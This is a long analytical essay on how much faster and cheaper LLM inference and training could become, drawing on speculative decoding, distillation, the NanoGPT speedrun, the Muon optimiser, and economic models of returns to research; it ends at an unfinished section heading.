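Quantising the values that a model computes as it runs is harder than quantising its parameters. In models above roughly 6.7 billion parameters, a few of the computed values are about a hundred times larger than the rest. A crude 8-bit scale must cover this whole range, so the ordinary values lose most of their detail. Engineers have found ways around this problem. But a developer who already uses 4 bits can reduce the amount of data read by at most another factor of four, and would probably lose accuracy well before reaching that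 limit.

### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding uses the idle arithmetic capacity. A small, fast model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, which takes about as long as producing one token. The large model accepts the predictions up to the first one it rejects and replaces that one with its own token. The small model then continues from there.

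Suppose the small model guesses four tokens at a time, and each guess has an 80% chance of being right if the ones before it were. Each pass of the large model then yields on average

$$1 + 0.8 + 0.8^2 + 0.8^3 + 0.8^4 \approx 3.4 \text{ tokens.}$$

If each guess takes 5% as long as a pass of the large model, the speedup is 2.8×. Guessing further ahead soon stops helping, because even unlimited guesses that took no time would yield only five tokens per pass at this success rate. Exceeding that limit requires a small model whose guesses match the large model's output more often.

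Michael Gschwind, in *AI: It's All About Inference Now*, says that speculative decoding commonly gives speedups of at least 2×. LayerSkip, a variant in which the large model's early layers guess the tokens, gains 1.34–2.16×. The benefit shrinks on a busy chip if conversations are short enough for batching to fill the arithmetic units. Checking five tokens per user would fill Rubin's arithmetic units at about 91 users instead of 456.

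Diffusion models take the idea further by producing many tokens at once and then refining them. In blog posts tagged “llm-performance”, Simon Willison measured 857 tokens per second from an experimental Google model of this kind in May 2025, and at least 500 from DiffusionGemma, a version that anyone can download, in June 2026. Google said the 2025 model matched one of its cheapest conventional models at five times the speed. Developers can't apply this method to existing models, so they have to train new ones.

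### Smaller and sparser models

Distillation reduces the work by training a small model to imitate a large one. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about a ninth of the reading and arithmetic of one with 70 billion. In Erdil's 2024 data, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 cost 20 cents per million tokens and the larger version cost 90 cents. The smaller model was thus 4.5 times cheaper, but only 2.7 times faster. By Erdil's rule of thumb, the shortest possible time per token grows with the square root of the number of parameters, partly because a smaller model still has to compute its layers one after another.

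These savings are useful only if the small model is good enough. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, which the company describes as a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex, launched in February 2026 at a claimed 1,000 tokens per second. When Willison asked both models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, the full model was much slower but drew a far better pelican. Developers can recover quality by training the small model for longer. Tadepalli cites an estimate that a tenfold saving in inference compute requires between 10 and 100 times as much training compute. That can be well worthwhile for a model with millions of users, but not for one that few people use.

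Mixture-of-experts models also reduce the work. Mixtral, for example, has 46.7 billion parameters and uses 12.9 billion for each token, which cuts the arithmetic by a factor of 3.6. But different tokens need different parts of the network, or "experts". If each token uses a random quarter of them, Erdil's formula gives the share of experts that the chip must read for *b* users as

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{4}\right)^b$$

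This is 25% for one user, 90% for eight and 99% for 16. When many users share a chip, the model saves almost no memory reads but still saves arithmetic, so a service needs very large batches to get the full benefit. The whole model also has to stay in memory.

Ordinary design choices can also make models slower than they need to be. *Making LLMs faster without sacrificing accuracy* trained more than 200 small models to test how a model's shape affects its speed. It concluded that Llama 3.2 puts too many of its parameters outside the attention layers for the best accuracy, and it found designs of the same size that ran 12–47% faster and were at least as accurate. These designs came from a careful search among known options. The experiments stopped at 3 billion parameters, and the best design gained far less at that size than at 1 billion.

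### Specialised hardware

Some companies avoid slow memory by keeping the model in small, fast memory on the chip itself. Each Groq chip can read its memory at about 80 terabytes per second but holds only 230 megabytes. According to Patel and Singh, Groq needs 576 chips, filling about nine racks, to give each user around 300 tokens per second from a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Cerebras makes a single chip the size of a whole silicon wafer, with 44 gigabytes of memory. Willison reports that Cerebras's service ran Llama 3.1 70B at 450 tokens per second in August 2024 and at 2,000 that October. Such a jump suggests that the new platform had plenty of easy tuning left. Codex-Spark, which also runs on Cerebras hardware, became about 30% faster within nine days of its launch.

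Cerebras's memory bandwidth of 21,000 terabytes per second would allow this model to generate 150,000 tokens per second even at 16 bits. The model actually runs at 2,000, so something other than memory bandwidth must be limiting it, presumably the many sequential steps and the delays between them. *LIMINAL* (2025), a mathematical model of decoding speed, also predicts diminishing returns from bandwidth. It estimates that quadrupling the bandwidth of current systems would make Llama 405B about three times faster for each user.

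The most extreme design comes from Taalas, a Canadian start-up that builds the parameters of a single model into the chip. In February 2026 it was serving Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens per second, about 18 times Erdil's limit for a model of that size on H100s. Part of the gain comes from heavy quantisation, to a mixture of 3 and 6 bits. The chip can run only that model, which was already 19 months old at the time.

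### How fast prices have fallen

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measures how these improvements show up in what customers pay. It combines token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark to estimate how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell. The number of tokens matters because a reasoning model with a low price per token can use so many tokens that each answer is still expensive.

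Among models that were the best value when released, the cost fell 5.3× a year on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and 11.7× a year on competition mathematics. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, the central estimate was a fall of 4.7× a year, but there were only 13 data points, and the 90% interval runs from a slight rise to a 32× fall.

To isolate technical progress, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models. These models can be run by anyone who downloads them, so sellers can't charge much above cost. Their prices fell by a factor of about 4.6 a year. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, the decline was about 3× a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5–6.8× on the science questions. Gundlach and colleagues call this algorithmic progress, which here also includes better data, distillation and mixture-of-experts.

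The figure depends heavily on which models are in the sample. Among all open-weight models, the same calculation for the science questions shows no progress (0.85× a year, interval 0.4–1.7×). The researchers suggest that many developers weren't trying to minimize the cost of a given score on this benchmark. They also cite a measured 3.1× gain in energy efficiency between 2023 and 2025 with hardware held constant, which is only about 1.8× a year. The hardware correction is also uncertain. It assumes that the cost of a given amount of computing falls by 30% a year, whereas NVIDIA projects that Rubin will cut the cost per token on one large model to a tenth of the previous generation's. NVIDIA may be overstating the gain, since it sells the hardware, but if customers see even half of it, hardware will explain more of the fall in prices over the next few years.

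In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes accepts the 3× figure and proposes that distillation explains most of it. As the largest models improve, so do the small models trained on their outputs, and each year a small model performs as well as a much bigger one used to. The price data fit this fairly well. The price of reaching the highest range of scores on the science questions fell 31× a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell 1.7×. Gundlach and colleagues mention distillation and mixture-of-experts as possible reasons. But neither they nor Byrnes measured how much of the 3× comes from distillation, and better training data would produce much the same pattern.

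If Byrnes is right, falling prices are weak evidence of how much hiring more people would improve inference efficiency. The gains would depend on continuing to train larger and better teacher models, which takes a great deal of compute. In Tadepalli's simulations of AI-driven research, the 3× figure gets half the weight in the estimate of efficiency progress. That may overstate what research alone can do, since part of the 3× would come from the teachers' training runs.

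For customers who always want the top-scoring model, the cost of running these benchmarks rose by between 3× and 18× a year, because the best models grew larger and reasoned at greater length.

### How far away are the limits?

The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* that 2025 systems were far from the physical limits on how fast they could generate text. He starts from a demonstration in which a 70-billion-parameter Llama on Cerebras hardware finished a task in 1,500 milliseconds, and lists ten ways to make it faster. Some reduce the number of tokens, for example by designing a programming language for models instead of people, or by making the model's reasoning terser. Others shrink the model or merge its layers. The rest change the hardware, through faster clocks and better cooling, chips with the parameters wired in, or computing with light. He wouldn't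 be surprised if all ten together cut the time to 10 milliseconds, a 150-fold improvement.

Taalas has since built one of the items on Gwern's list. Patel and Singh note that fetching a number from external memory takes hundreds of times as much energy as doing arithmetic with it, which also suggests there is room for improvement. But Gwern's total is a guess, and his methods overlap. Quantisation, pruning (deleting parameters that matter little) and distillation all remove redundancy from the same model, so using one leaves less for the others to remove. Computing with light is also a long way off. Patel and Singh expect optical technology to be useful first for connecting chips.

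Byrnes's ceiling on tuning applies to a given model on a given chip, while Gwern lets the model, the task and the chip change, so the two claims are compatible. Erdil's comparison with real providers suggests that a team tuning an existing service can usually make it only a few times faster. Gwern's 150× gain would require new chips and retrained models. Some of that work needs only good engineers, but much of it also needs factories and training runs.

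New chips also make old tuning less effective. Lenovo Press lists the B200, NVIDIA's previous flagship, at 7.7 terabytes per second and 4.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second with 8-bit numbers. Rubin has 2.5 times the bandwidth and 3.9 times the arithmetic capacity. Ignoring caches, 292 users are enough to use all of a B200's arithmetic capacity but only 64% of Rubin's. Similarly, the H100 does poorly with a single user because launch delays that hardly mattered on a slow chip take up most of the time on a fast one. Each generation therefore creates new easy gains, but many of them only restore lost efficiency, as with larger training clusters.

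### Paying for speed

Users can already pay to run some existing models faster. In February 2026, Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6, then its leading model. Willison reports that it was 2.5 times faster and, after an introductory discount, cost six times as much ($30 per million input tokens instead of $5, and $150 per million output tokens instead of $25). In 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot offered a faster version of Kimi K2, which it described as the same model. It ran at 40 tokens per second instead of 10 and cost four times the usual price once a launch discount ended.

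Neither company needed a new idea to do this. In the Rubin example, cutting the number of users per chip from 160 to 32 makes each user's answers 2.5 times faster and doubles the cost per token. Splitting the model across more chips would increase both speed and cost further. Anthropic may have used another method, and its sixfold price may include a substantial profit margin. But a company that can sell the same model at two speeds has evidently chosen to run the standard version below its top speed, because most customers prefer a lower price.

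## How much cheaper could training become?

Engineers can often make a trained model run only a few times faster before they reach a known limit. No comparable limit is known for training, because nobody knows the least arithmetic needed to reach a given level of capability. One way to judge how much improvement remains is to watch people search for savings, as many have done publicly since 2024 in a contest called the NanoGPT speedrun.

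### The speedrun

The contest's founder, Keller Jordan (2024), gives the rules in *Modded-NanoGPT*. Contestants use eight NVIDIA H100 chips to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 or lower on unseen web text as fast as they can. At a loss of 3.28, the model is about as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among 27 equally likely ones (*e*^3.28 ≈ 27). They can change almost anything about the model and how it learns, but not the training text. Because results vary from run to run, contestants must submit enough runs to show that their average loss meets the target.

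The starting point was a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that took 45 minutes to train a model to match the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, counted 77 records by 36 contributors up to March 2026, including four records shared with AI agents. By then the training time had fallen to 1.43 minutes (about 86 seconds), a 31× speedup. In May 2026 three Yale students cut it to 81.2 seconds (djdumpling, 2026, *modded nanoGPT WR*).

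The five largest steps among the first 21 records all came within six months:

| Record | Date | Minutes before | Minutes after | Speedup | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | June 2024 | 45 | 31.4 | 1.43× | Better-tuned step size, newer encoding of word order |
| 3 | October 2024 | 31.4 | 24.9 | 1.26× | The Muon optimiser |
| 5 | October 2024 | 22.3 | 15.2 | 1.47× | New activation function, rescaling inside attention, better starting values |
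| 9 | November 2024 | 10.8 | 8.2 | 1.32× | Shortcuts that carry early information to later layers |
| 12 | November 2024 | 7.2 | 5.03 | 1.43× | FlexAttention |

Record 12 is a good example of low-hanging fruit. The contestant's work consisted mostly of switching to FlexAttention, a software library that had just come out. The library lets a programmer choose which tokens a model compares with one another, and then efficiently computes only those comparisons.

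The gain per record has since shrunk about tenfold. The first 20 improvements each made training 1.15× faster, on average. The next 56 averaged 1.013×, although they came more often, at about four a month instead of two or three.

The search had also seemed to stall before. The record stayed near three minutes until July 2025, then fell by another 20% in three months, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. In January 2026, a single change saved 5.1 seconds by giving the model a table of learned numbers for pairs of neighbouring tokens (ClassicLarry, 2026, *New Record*). The model can look up what usually follows a common pair instead of working it out.

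METR used an AI assistant to sort the records by how hard the ideas behind them were to think of. Shallow and moderate ideas account for about 21× of the 31× speedup. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries contributed 6.7×, adaptations of existing work 3.0×, and new inventions 1.6×. Only one of the first 20 records relied on an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. The sorting is subjective, but it is consistent with contestants first catching up with published research and then having to come up with new techniques.

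The Yale students' attempt shows how hard the search has become. They tried a couple of dozen changes, and most made things worse. A narrower network ran 13 seconds faster but missed the target loss. Training on shorter passages first should have saved three seconds, but each change of length forced the software to recompile the program, which took longer than the time saved. At this stage a useful improvement can be smaller than the random variation between runs, so researchers must repeat runs many times to detect it.

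The change that worked took about 15 lines of code. When a Transformer compares tokens, part of the result for each token repeats information the token already carries. The students subtracted some of this repetition and let the model learn how much to remove in each part of the network. This lowered the loss enough to drop 30 of the 1,440 scheduled training steps, for a net saving of 0.6 seconds, or 0.7%.

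Most of the contest's gains came from reducing the amount of arithmetic (FLOP) needed for training. By early 2025, contestants had cut the training text from 10 billion tokens to 0.73 billion, a factor of 13.7, and the training time had fallen 15-fold, so the time per token had hardly changed. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Hans Gundlach (2026) estimates that other savings contributed a factor of only about 1.1 over the whole contest. He used AI models to reconstruct the FLOP counts, so the exact figure is uncertain. Karpathy's starting program was already well tuned to the hardware, so better kernels could add little.

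### How Muon works

Muon is an optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters during training. At each step, the computer calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the loss, and the optimiser uses this information to make the adjustments. AdamW, the usual optimiser, chooses the size of each parameter's adjustment separately. But most of a Transformer's parameters belong to matrices, tables of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another, and Muon adjusts each matrix as a whole.

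Any adjustment *G* to a matrix has the form

$$G = U S V^{\mathsf T}$$

where *U* and *V* describe a set of independent directions and *S* lists the strength of the adjustment in each. Usually a few directions are far stronger than the rest. Muon replaces *G* with roughly *UV*^T, which makes the strengths nearly equal, so the matrix also learns in directions that an ordinary step would barely touch.

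Calculating *U*, *S* and *V* exactly would be too slow. Muon instead scales *G* down to get a matrix *X* and applies the following formula five times:

$$X \leftarrow 3.4445\,X - 4.7750\,(XX^{\mathsf T})X + 2.0315\,(XX^{\mathsf T})^2X$$

Each pass turns a strength *s* into 3.4445*s* − 4.7750*s*³ + 2.0315*s*⁵. After five passes, strengths of 0.5 and 0.1 become about 0.77 and 0.71, so a fivefold difference shrinks to 8%. The formula needs only matrix multiplications, which AI chips do very quickly. Jordan reports that models trained with Muon learn about 1.5 times as much from each token, and that Muon adds less than 2% to the running time.

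The underlying numerical method dates from 1933. Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse suggested using it in training, and Jordan's group found good settings by trial and error in an earlier speedrun on small photographs.

### Do the gains carry over to large models?

Muon's gains carry over to large models, at least in part. METR notes that the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models, adopted it. Jordan expects some other tricks not to scale, particularly those that impose extra structure on the network.

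In October 2024 Jordan applied the contest's methods to a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, and cost $233 to train, compared with $576 using Karpathy's program. That is a 2.5× saving, whereas the same methods had made the small model train about 3.5 times faster. The two comparisons use different measures, so the smaller gain may not be entirely due to model size. Gundlach compared training curves at both sizes and found similar gains, slightly larger for the small model. He also warns that some tricks may work only at one size.

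Even 1.5 billion parameters is tiny by current standards, so these tests are weak evidence of how the whole collection of tricks would work in a leading model. They also don't show the gains growing strongly with scale, whereas the gains from switching from LSTMs to Transformers did.

The contest can also reject methods that would help large models. Several optimisers that djdumpling and his classmates tried keep long-running averages of past adjustments. One averages over tens of thousands of steps, but a record attempt lasts about 1,450, which is too short for the method to work. It might do well in a training run lasting months.

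### GPT-2 for $73

A separate project by Karpathy, nanochat, aims to match the largest GPT-2, which has about 1.6 billion parameters. The project's *Leaderboard* ranks programs by how long they take, on eight H100s, to train a model that beats that GPT-2's overall score on 22 tests. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 for a week on 32 of Google's TPU v3 processors, which would have cost about $43,000 at rental prices. In January 2026 Willison quoted Karpathy as reporting a better score after 3.04 hours of training, for about $73. Many of the latest improvements had come from the speedrun.

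The cost had fallen by a factor of about 600 in seven years, or 2.5× a year. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suggests how this might break down:

| Source of saving | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | Epoch AI's estimate of 30% a year |
| Better learning methods | 5× | Byrnes's guess |
| Systems tuning | 2.5× | Byrnes's guess |
| Better data | 8× | Byrnes's guess |

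The factors multiply to 600, but this is weak evidence for the split, because he was looking for numbers that could explain a total he already knew. He says he didn't check them in detail.

The hardware factor is the best supported. An improvement of 30% a year for seven years gives 6.3×. Gundlach gets 11× by comparing the price and peak speed of a TPU v3 with those of an H100, but he uses the H100's peak for 8-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers, as on the TPU, the H100's peak is half as high and the gain is about 5.5×. At the $3 per chip-hour that nanochat's bill implies, the 16-bit gain is 6.3×, which matches the first estimate. All other improvements together then have to account for roughly 94×.

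Patel and Han's experiment offers a check on Byrnes's estimate of a 40× saving from data and learning methods together. In the experiment, the separate savings from newer data and newer recipes multiply to 44×, but changing both at once saved only about 15×. If the same holds for nanochat, a factor of about 6 must have come from systems tuning or from methods that Patel and Han's recipes left out.

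That is more than Byrnes allows for tuning, though it is consistent with Gundlach's figures. Using his hardware factor of 10×, he attributes about 2.25× to better use of the chips between GPT-2 and Karpathy's 2024 reproduction. With a hardware factor of 5.5×, the 2.25× becomes about 4×. He warns that some of his inputs could be wrong by a factor of four.

The data factor also combines the gains from better text and from less repetition. OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on the same text about ten times, which teaches a model less than fresh text would. Gundlach suspects that better text accounts for only a 2–4× saving, and that much of the apparent data gain came from training on more text and going through it only once.

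Estimates of progress that leave out chip prices differ even more. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) say in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. METR cites almost the same figure from Parker Whitfill, a co-author of that paper, but only about 75× from Gundlach. Yet Whitfill and Gundlach agree that the arithmetic needed fell by 1.6–1.7× a year, or about 27–41× in total.

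They therefore disagree mostly about how much faster the same arithmetic now runs. Whitfill's 700× already includes the benefit of switching to 16-bit numbers, so multiplying it by the fall in the price of 16-bit arithmetic would be the double counting Byrnes describes.

### How much further could it go?

A model's loss can never reach zero, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, no reader can know for certain what name a novelist will give the next character. Hoffmann and colleagues, who corrected Kaplan's scaling rule, estimated a floor of 1.69 for their data. Gundlach and colleagues fitted curves to other data and got a floor of 1.9.

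This floor limits how well a model can predict text, but not how little compute training can use to reach a loss above the floor, such as the speedrun's 3.28. It also helps explain why tiny improvements in loss can be valuable. On Gundlach and colleagues' curve for modern Transformers, reducing the part of the loss above the floor by 1% takes about 11% more compute, and halving it takes about 1,700 times as much. A method that achieves the same reduction without extra compute therefore improves efficiency by that factor.

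People who expect much larger savings often point to the human brain. A person who hears and reads 20,000 words a day takes in about 150 million words by the age of 20. The model in the first section's example was trained on 17 trillion tokens, or roughly 13 trillion words, which is almost 90,000 times as many. Even the speedrun's model, as of early 2025, was trained on nearly four times as many words as the 20-year-old has taken in, and it writes far worse than a teenager.

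The gap in computation is probably much smaller. A common rough figure for the brain is 10^15 FLOP per second, or about 6 × 10^23 FLOP over 20 years. A 10^25 FLOP training run uses 16 times as much, and the largest runs use hundreds of times as much. But estimates of the brain's speed vary by several orders of magnitude, and at 10^17 FLOP per second the gap nearly disappears. At 10^15 FLOP per second, the brain does thousands of times more computation per word than the model, though much of that computation is for seeing and moving. The brain may need little text partly because it does so much computation on each word, and copying that approach would save data without saving much compute.

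Forethought's 2025 estimate goes well beyond the brain's efficiency. It allows for 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of efficiency gains between the point at which AI can take over AI research and effective physical limits. How long those gains would take depends on the rate of progress. Six orders of magnitude would take six years at 10× a year, Ho's best guess for recent progress, but 29 years at the 1.6× a year that Gundlach measured for small models.

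The brain shows that a physical system can learn a great deal from little text, but not that AI researchers will soon find out how. The same evidence existed in 1960, when it would have been a very poor guide to the date of any discovery. People also learn from sight, touch and their own experiments, and they start with a brain that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years. If a child learns quickly because of that inherited structure, researchers may have to find the structure too, and the work of finding it isn't counted in the child's 20 years of learning. A method that suits neurons also might not run well on AI chips, because even if it needed far fewer operations, it could leave most of the chip idle while it waits for data.

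### Small changes and new paradigms

Gundlach thinks training could plausibly become several orders of magnitude more efficient before progress levels off, especially if researchers can make larger changes to the architecture. Achieving this through small changes could take a long time. Another thousandfold speedup would take more than 500 records at the average gain of the speedrun's later records, or about 1,000 at the Yale students' 0.7%. Many people can look for such changes at once, since each takes only a little code and a few short training runs, but there may not be a thousand left to find.

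A new paradigm might bring much larger gains in one step. Byrnes thinks tuning can bring only limited gains, but he expects a future kind of AI to need very little compute and no large collection of training text. He bases this expectation on his views about how intelligence works.

The speedrun isn't a good place to look for such a paradigm. djdumpling points out that an addition to the current program only has to help, whereas a replacement for part of it has to beat something experts have tuned for months. A new paradigm would replace almost everything at once, so its first version could easily lose to the existing program even if it would have been much better after a few years of work.

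## Do more researchers find more gains?

If another thousandfold speedup has to come from hundreds of small changes, a larger workforce should find them sooner. How much sooner depends on how often people duplicate one another's work and how quickly the easy changes run out. The economist Charles Jones published a model of economic growth in 1995 that accounts for both effects, and Cunningham and colleagues base their analysis of AI research on it.

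### The Jones model

In its simplest form, the model is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

where *A* is algorithmic efficiency, *dA/dt* is the speed at which it rises, and *L* is the number of researchers. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of efficiency, which is *L*^λ/*A*^β.

The exponent λ describes how much extra researchers add at a given moment. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. The gain is smaller when λ is below 1, because some researchers repeat each other's experiments or get in each other's way. At λ = 0.5, doubling the staff makes progress only 2^0.5, or about 1.41, times as fast. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) cites a statistical review of earlier studies of research in general, which found that this crowding effect is fairly strong.

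The exponent β describes how much harder ideas become to find. If β is 0, a constant staff can keep efficiency growing by the same percentage every year. If β is above 0, that growth rate falls as efficiency rises. At β = 0.5, for example, it halves each time efficiency quadruples. A negative β would mean that each discovery makes the next one easier.

Suppose λ and β are both 0.5, efficiency starts at 1, and the existing staff are raising it at an annual rate of 100%. The laboratory then doubles its staff once and never hires again.

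| Years later | Efficiency with original staff | Efficiency with doubled staff | Ratio | Growth rate, original staff | Growth rate, doubled staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 141% |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 1.30 | 67% | 83% |
| 2 | 4 | 5.8 | 1.46 | 50% | 59% |
| 5 | 12.3 | 20.6 | 1.68 | 29% | 31% |
| 10 | 36 | 65 | 1.81 | 17% | 18% |

Doubling the number of researchers immediately speeds up progress by a factor of 2^λ. But the larger team uses up the easy ideas sooner, and after ten years AI efficiency is growing hardly any faster than it would have with the smaller team. The ratio of efficiency with the larger team to efficiency with the smaller one approaches 2^(λ/β), which is 2 in this case.

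The quantity λ/β is called the returns to research. If the number of researchers grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of efficiency settles at λ/β times that rate. When λ is 1, λ/β equals Ho's elasticity, the number of times efficiency doubles each time the total work done so far doubles. If each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much work as the one before, the returns are 1. If it takes three times as much, they are 0.63, and if it takes one and a half times as much, they are 1.7.

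Most AI laboratories are growing, so a one-time doubling of staff comes on top of hiring that would have happened anyway. Suppose a laboratory's staff and efficiency both triple every year, which implies returns of 1. If it doubles its staff once and then goes on tripling them each year, its efficiency ends up twice as high as it would have been. That puts it about seven and a half months ahead of its old schedule, which is how long efficiency takes to double at that rate. The lead doesn't grow after that. To keep efficiency growing faster, the laboratory would have to permanently raise the rate at which its staff grows.

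### Evidence from other industries

Chip-making is the best-known example of ideas getting harder to find. The industry has doubled the density of transistors on a chip about every two years for half a century. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated that a doubling takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

The working-paper version by Bloom and colleagues (2017) also covers the whole American economy. They divided spending on research and similar investments by the earnings of college-educated men to estimate how many researchers the money could hire. That number has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, but productivity growth has not sped up. Growth per researcher has fallen by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years.

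They then calculated β for each industry, assuming that λ is 1. It is 3.4 for the whole economy and between 3.7 and 7.2 for corn and wheat yields, depending on the crop and on which research they counted. For chips it is only 0.2. The returns to research, which are 1/β here, are therefore about 0.3 for the economy and about 5 for chips.

Research in the chip industry has high returns, even though the industry needs 18 times as many researchers to make the same progress. Chip density grew by 35% a year while output per researcher fell by about 7% a year, so each doubling of research effort went with roughly five doublings of density. Output per researcher fell mainly because companies kept adding researchers. So a falling number of discoveries per person, as in the NanoGPT speedrun, doesn't mean that more people would be useless. Their usefulness depends on how much progress they add in total.

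Ideas do not always get harder to find. In cancer research, Bloom and colleagues found that output per researcher rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s before it fell. Output per researcher can rise like this in a young field when new tools open up many problems at once. It would be hard for AI researchers to tell whether their field is in such a period.

All these estimates assume that the researchers caused the progress. Erdil and colleagues tested this assumption on American productivity figures from 1948 to 2014. Research effort and productivity both rose fairly smoothly, with a correlation of 0.97. Because the two series moved together so closely, the 67 years of data gave about as much information about λ and β separately as three independent years would. Their best estimate of λ was 1.33, with a standard error of about 0.8, so they couldn't rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that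 hiring more researchers has no effect.

These data provide little support for the belief that research drives productivity. Anyone who already believes it can still use them to estimate the returns, and Erdil and colleagues get about 0.25, close to Bloom and colleagues' figure. The problem is worse for AI because its record is much shorter.

### Estimates for software

Erdil and colleagues also estimated the returns to research in several kinds of software. The most detailed data came from Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers have improved continually. Erdil's team converted each gain in its playing strength into the amount of computing that would have produced the same gain, with about 100 points of chess rating counting as one doubling of efficiency. Their model had to allow for sudden jumps, because Stockfish improved abruptly in 2020 when its developers added a neural network.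 For most of the other fields, they had so few data points that they started from vague assumptions about the likely values and used the data to narrow them down.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) collected the central estimates shown here. The 90% ranges are included where Erdil and colleagues give them.

| Field | Central estimate of returns | 90% range | Eventual gain from doubling research effort |
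|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | 2.6× |
| Chess | 0.8 | – | 1.7× |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 | 3.0× |
| Checking whether a set of true-or-false conditions can all hold | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 | 11× |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed limits) | 1.1 | 0.25–3.1 | 2.1× |

The wide ranges matter more than the central figures. In linear programming, doubling the research effort might eventually make programs anywhere from 19% more efficient to more than eight times as efficient. Image recognition is the closest of these fields to today's language models, but its range also includes values above and below 1. Its efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022, and Erdil and colleagues measured research effort by the number of researchers in the field.

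Eth and Davidson add a much rougher estimate for algorithms in general. They use a survey of many families of algorithms, in which the median family became 28% more efficient each year on large problems. American programming jobs and computer science degrees both grew by around 7% a year, and dividing 28% by 7% gives returns of about 4. They advise readers to take this "with an especially large grain of salt". Most programmers don't invent algorithms, so growth in their number is a poor measure of how much work went into finding faster ones. The same survey found that close to half the families had hardly improved over several decades. Some problems probably have no fast solution, however many people look for one.

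For AI as a whole, Eth and Davidson's best guess is that the returns are between 1 and 4. They raised the estimates above to account for improvements after training and for new abilities that efficiency doesn't capture, each of which might double the figure. The sizes of these adjustments are judgement calls. They then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a world in which the amount of hardware stays fixed, since past researchers had more computing power every year. They want to know whether AI systems that do AI research could keep speeding up their own progress, which in their model requires returns above 1. Hiring has no such threshold, and a laboratory with returns of 0.5 still gets 1.4 times the efficiency in the long run by doubling its staff.

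The speedrun provides a rough check on how quickly gains run out when the scale of the work is fixed. Contestants made training about 16 times faster in roughly the first eight months, and about another 1.9 times faster over the next 14. If their total effort was constant, the Jones model fits these figures with a β of about 1.5. With no duplicated effort, the returns would be about two thirds, so doubling the number of contestants would eventually make the program about 1.6 times faster than it would otherwise be.

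Nobody has counted the hours that contestants spent, so the calculation is only an illustration. If effort rose over time, ideas got harder to find even faster than it implies. But many early records used techniques that other people had already published, and the contest's total leaves out their work. Early progress therefore took contestants unusually little effort, which makes the later slowdown look worse than it would in a field that had to invent everything itself.

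### The case for an elasticity of 0.8

A higher estimate of what researchers contribute comes from Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*. They studied about five decades of AI using a formula that combines people and computing power:

$$\text{output} = \text{constant} \times K^{0.2} L^{0.8}$$

*K* is the stock of computing capacity and *L* is the number of Americans in computing occupations. The formula was applied to several kinds of output, including scientific papers, patents, chess ratings and test scores. At the elasticity of 0.8, doubling the number of people multiplies output by 1.74. The formula has no β, so the extra output continues indefinitely.

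Douglas and Verstyuk based the 0.8 on how research organisations in the United States divide their income, not on data about AI. About 80% of the value these organisations add goes to employees. In standard economic theory, a business that spends its money well pays for each input in proportion to what it contributes, so its payroll share equals the elasticity. Douglas and Verstyuk then compared the formula with the historical record, adjusting only the constant.

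The formula fits the record reasonably well. It explains why papers and patents doubled about once a decade while computing capacity doubled every two years. If output grows with the fifth root of capacity, capacity must double five times for output to double once. But test scores and chess ratings doubled roughly every two and a half to three years. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest this may be because AI has been using a growing share of all computing capacity, which their data would miss. For example, NVIDIA's revenue rose from 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022.

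A good fit is weak evidence for this particular split between people and machines, because all the series rise over time and different exponents might have fit them about as well. The payroll figure also covers research organisations of every kind, most of which need far less computing power than an AI company.

The same theory predicts a smaller gain for AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of developing AI models. If these companies also spend their money well, the elasticity of research effort with respect to staff is about a third. Doubling the staff then raises research effort by about 26%, rather than the 74% implied by the other payroll data.

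Neither figure is likely to hold if a company doubles its staff without buying new equipment. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, used American data on patent applications from 1968 to 2019 and found that researchers and their equipment can replace each other only to a limited extent, so additional researchers contribute less when equipment is short.

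### Returns at the leading laboratories

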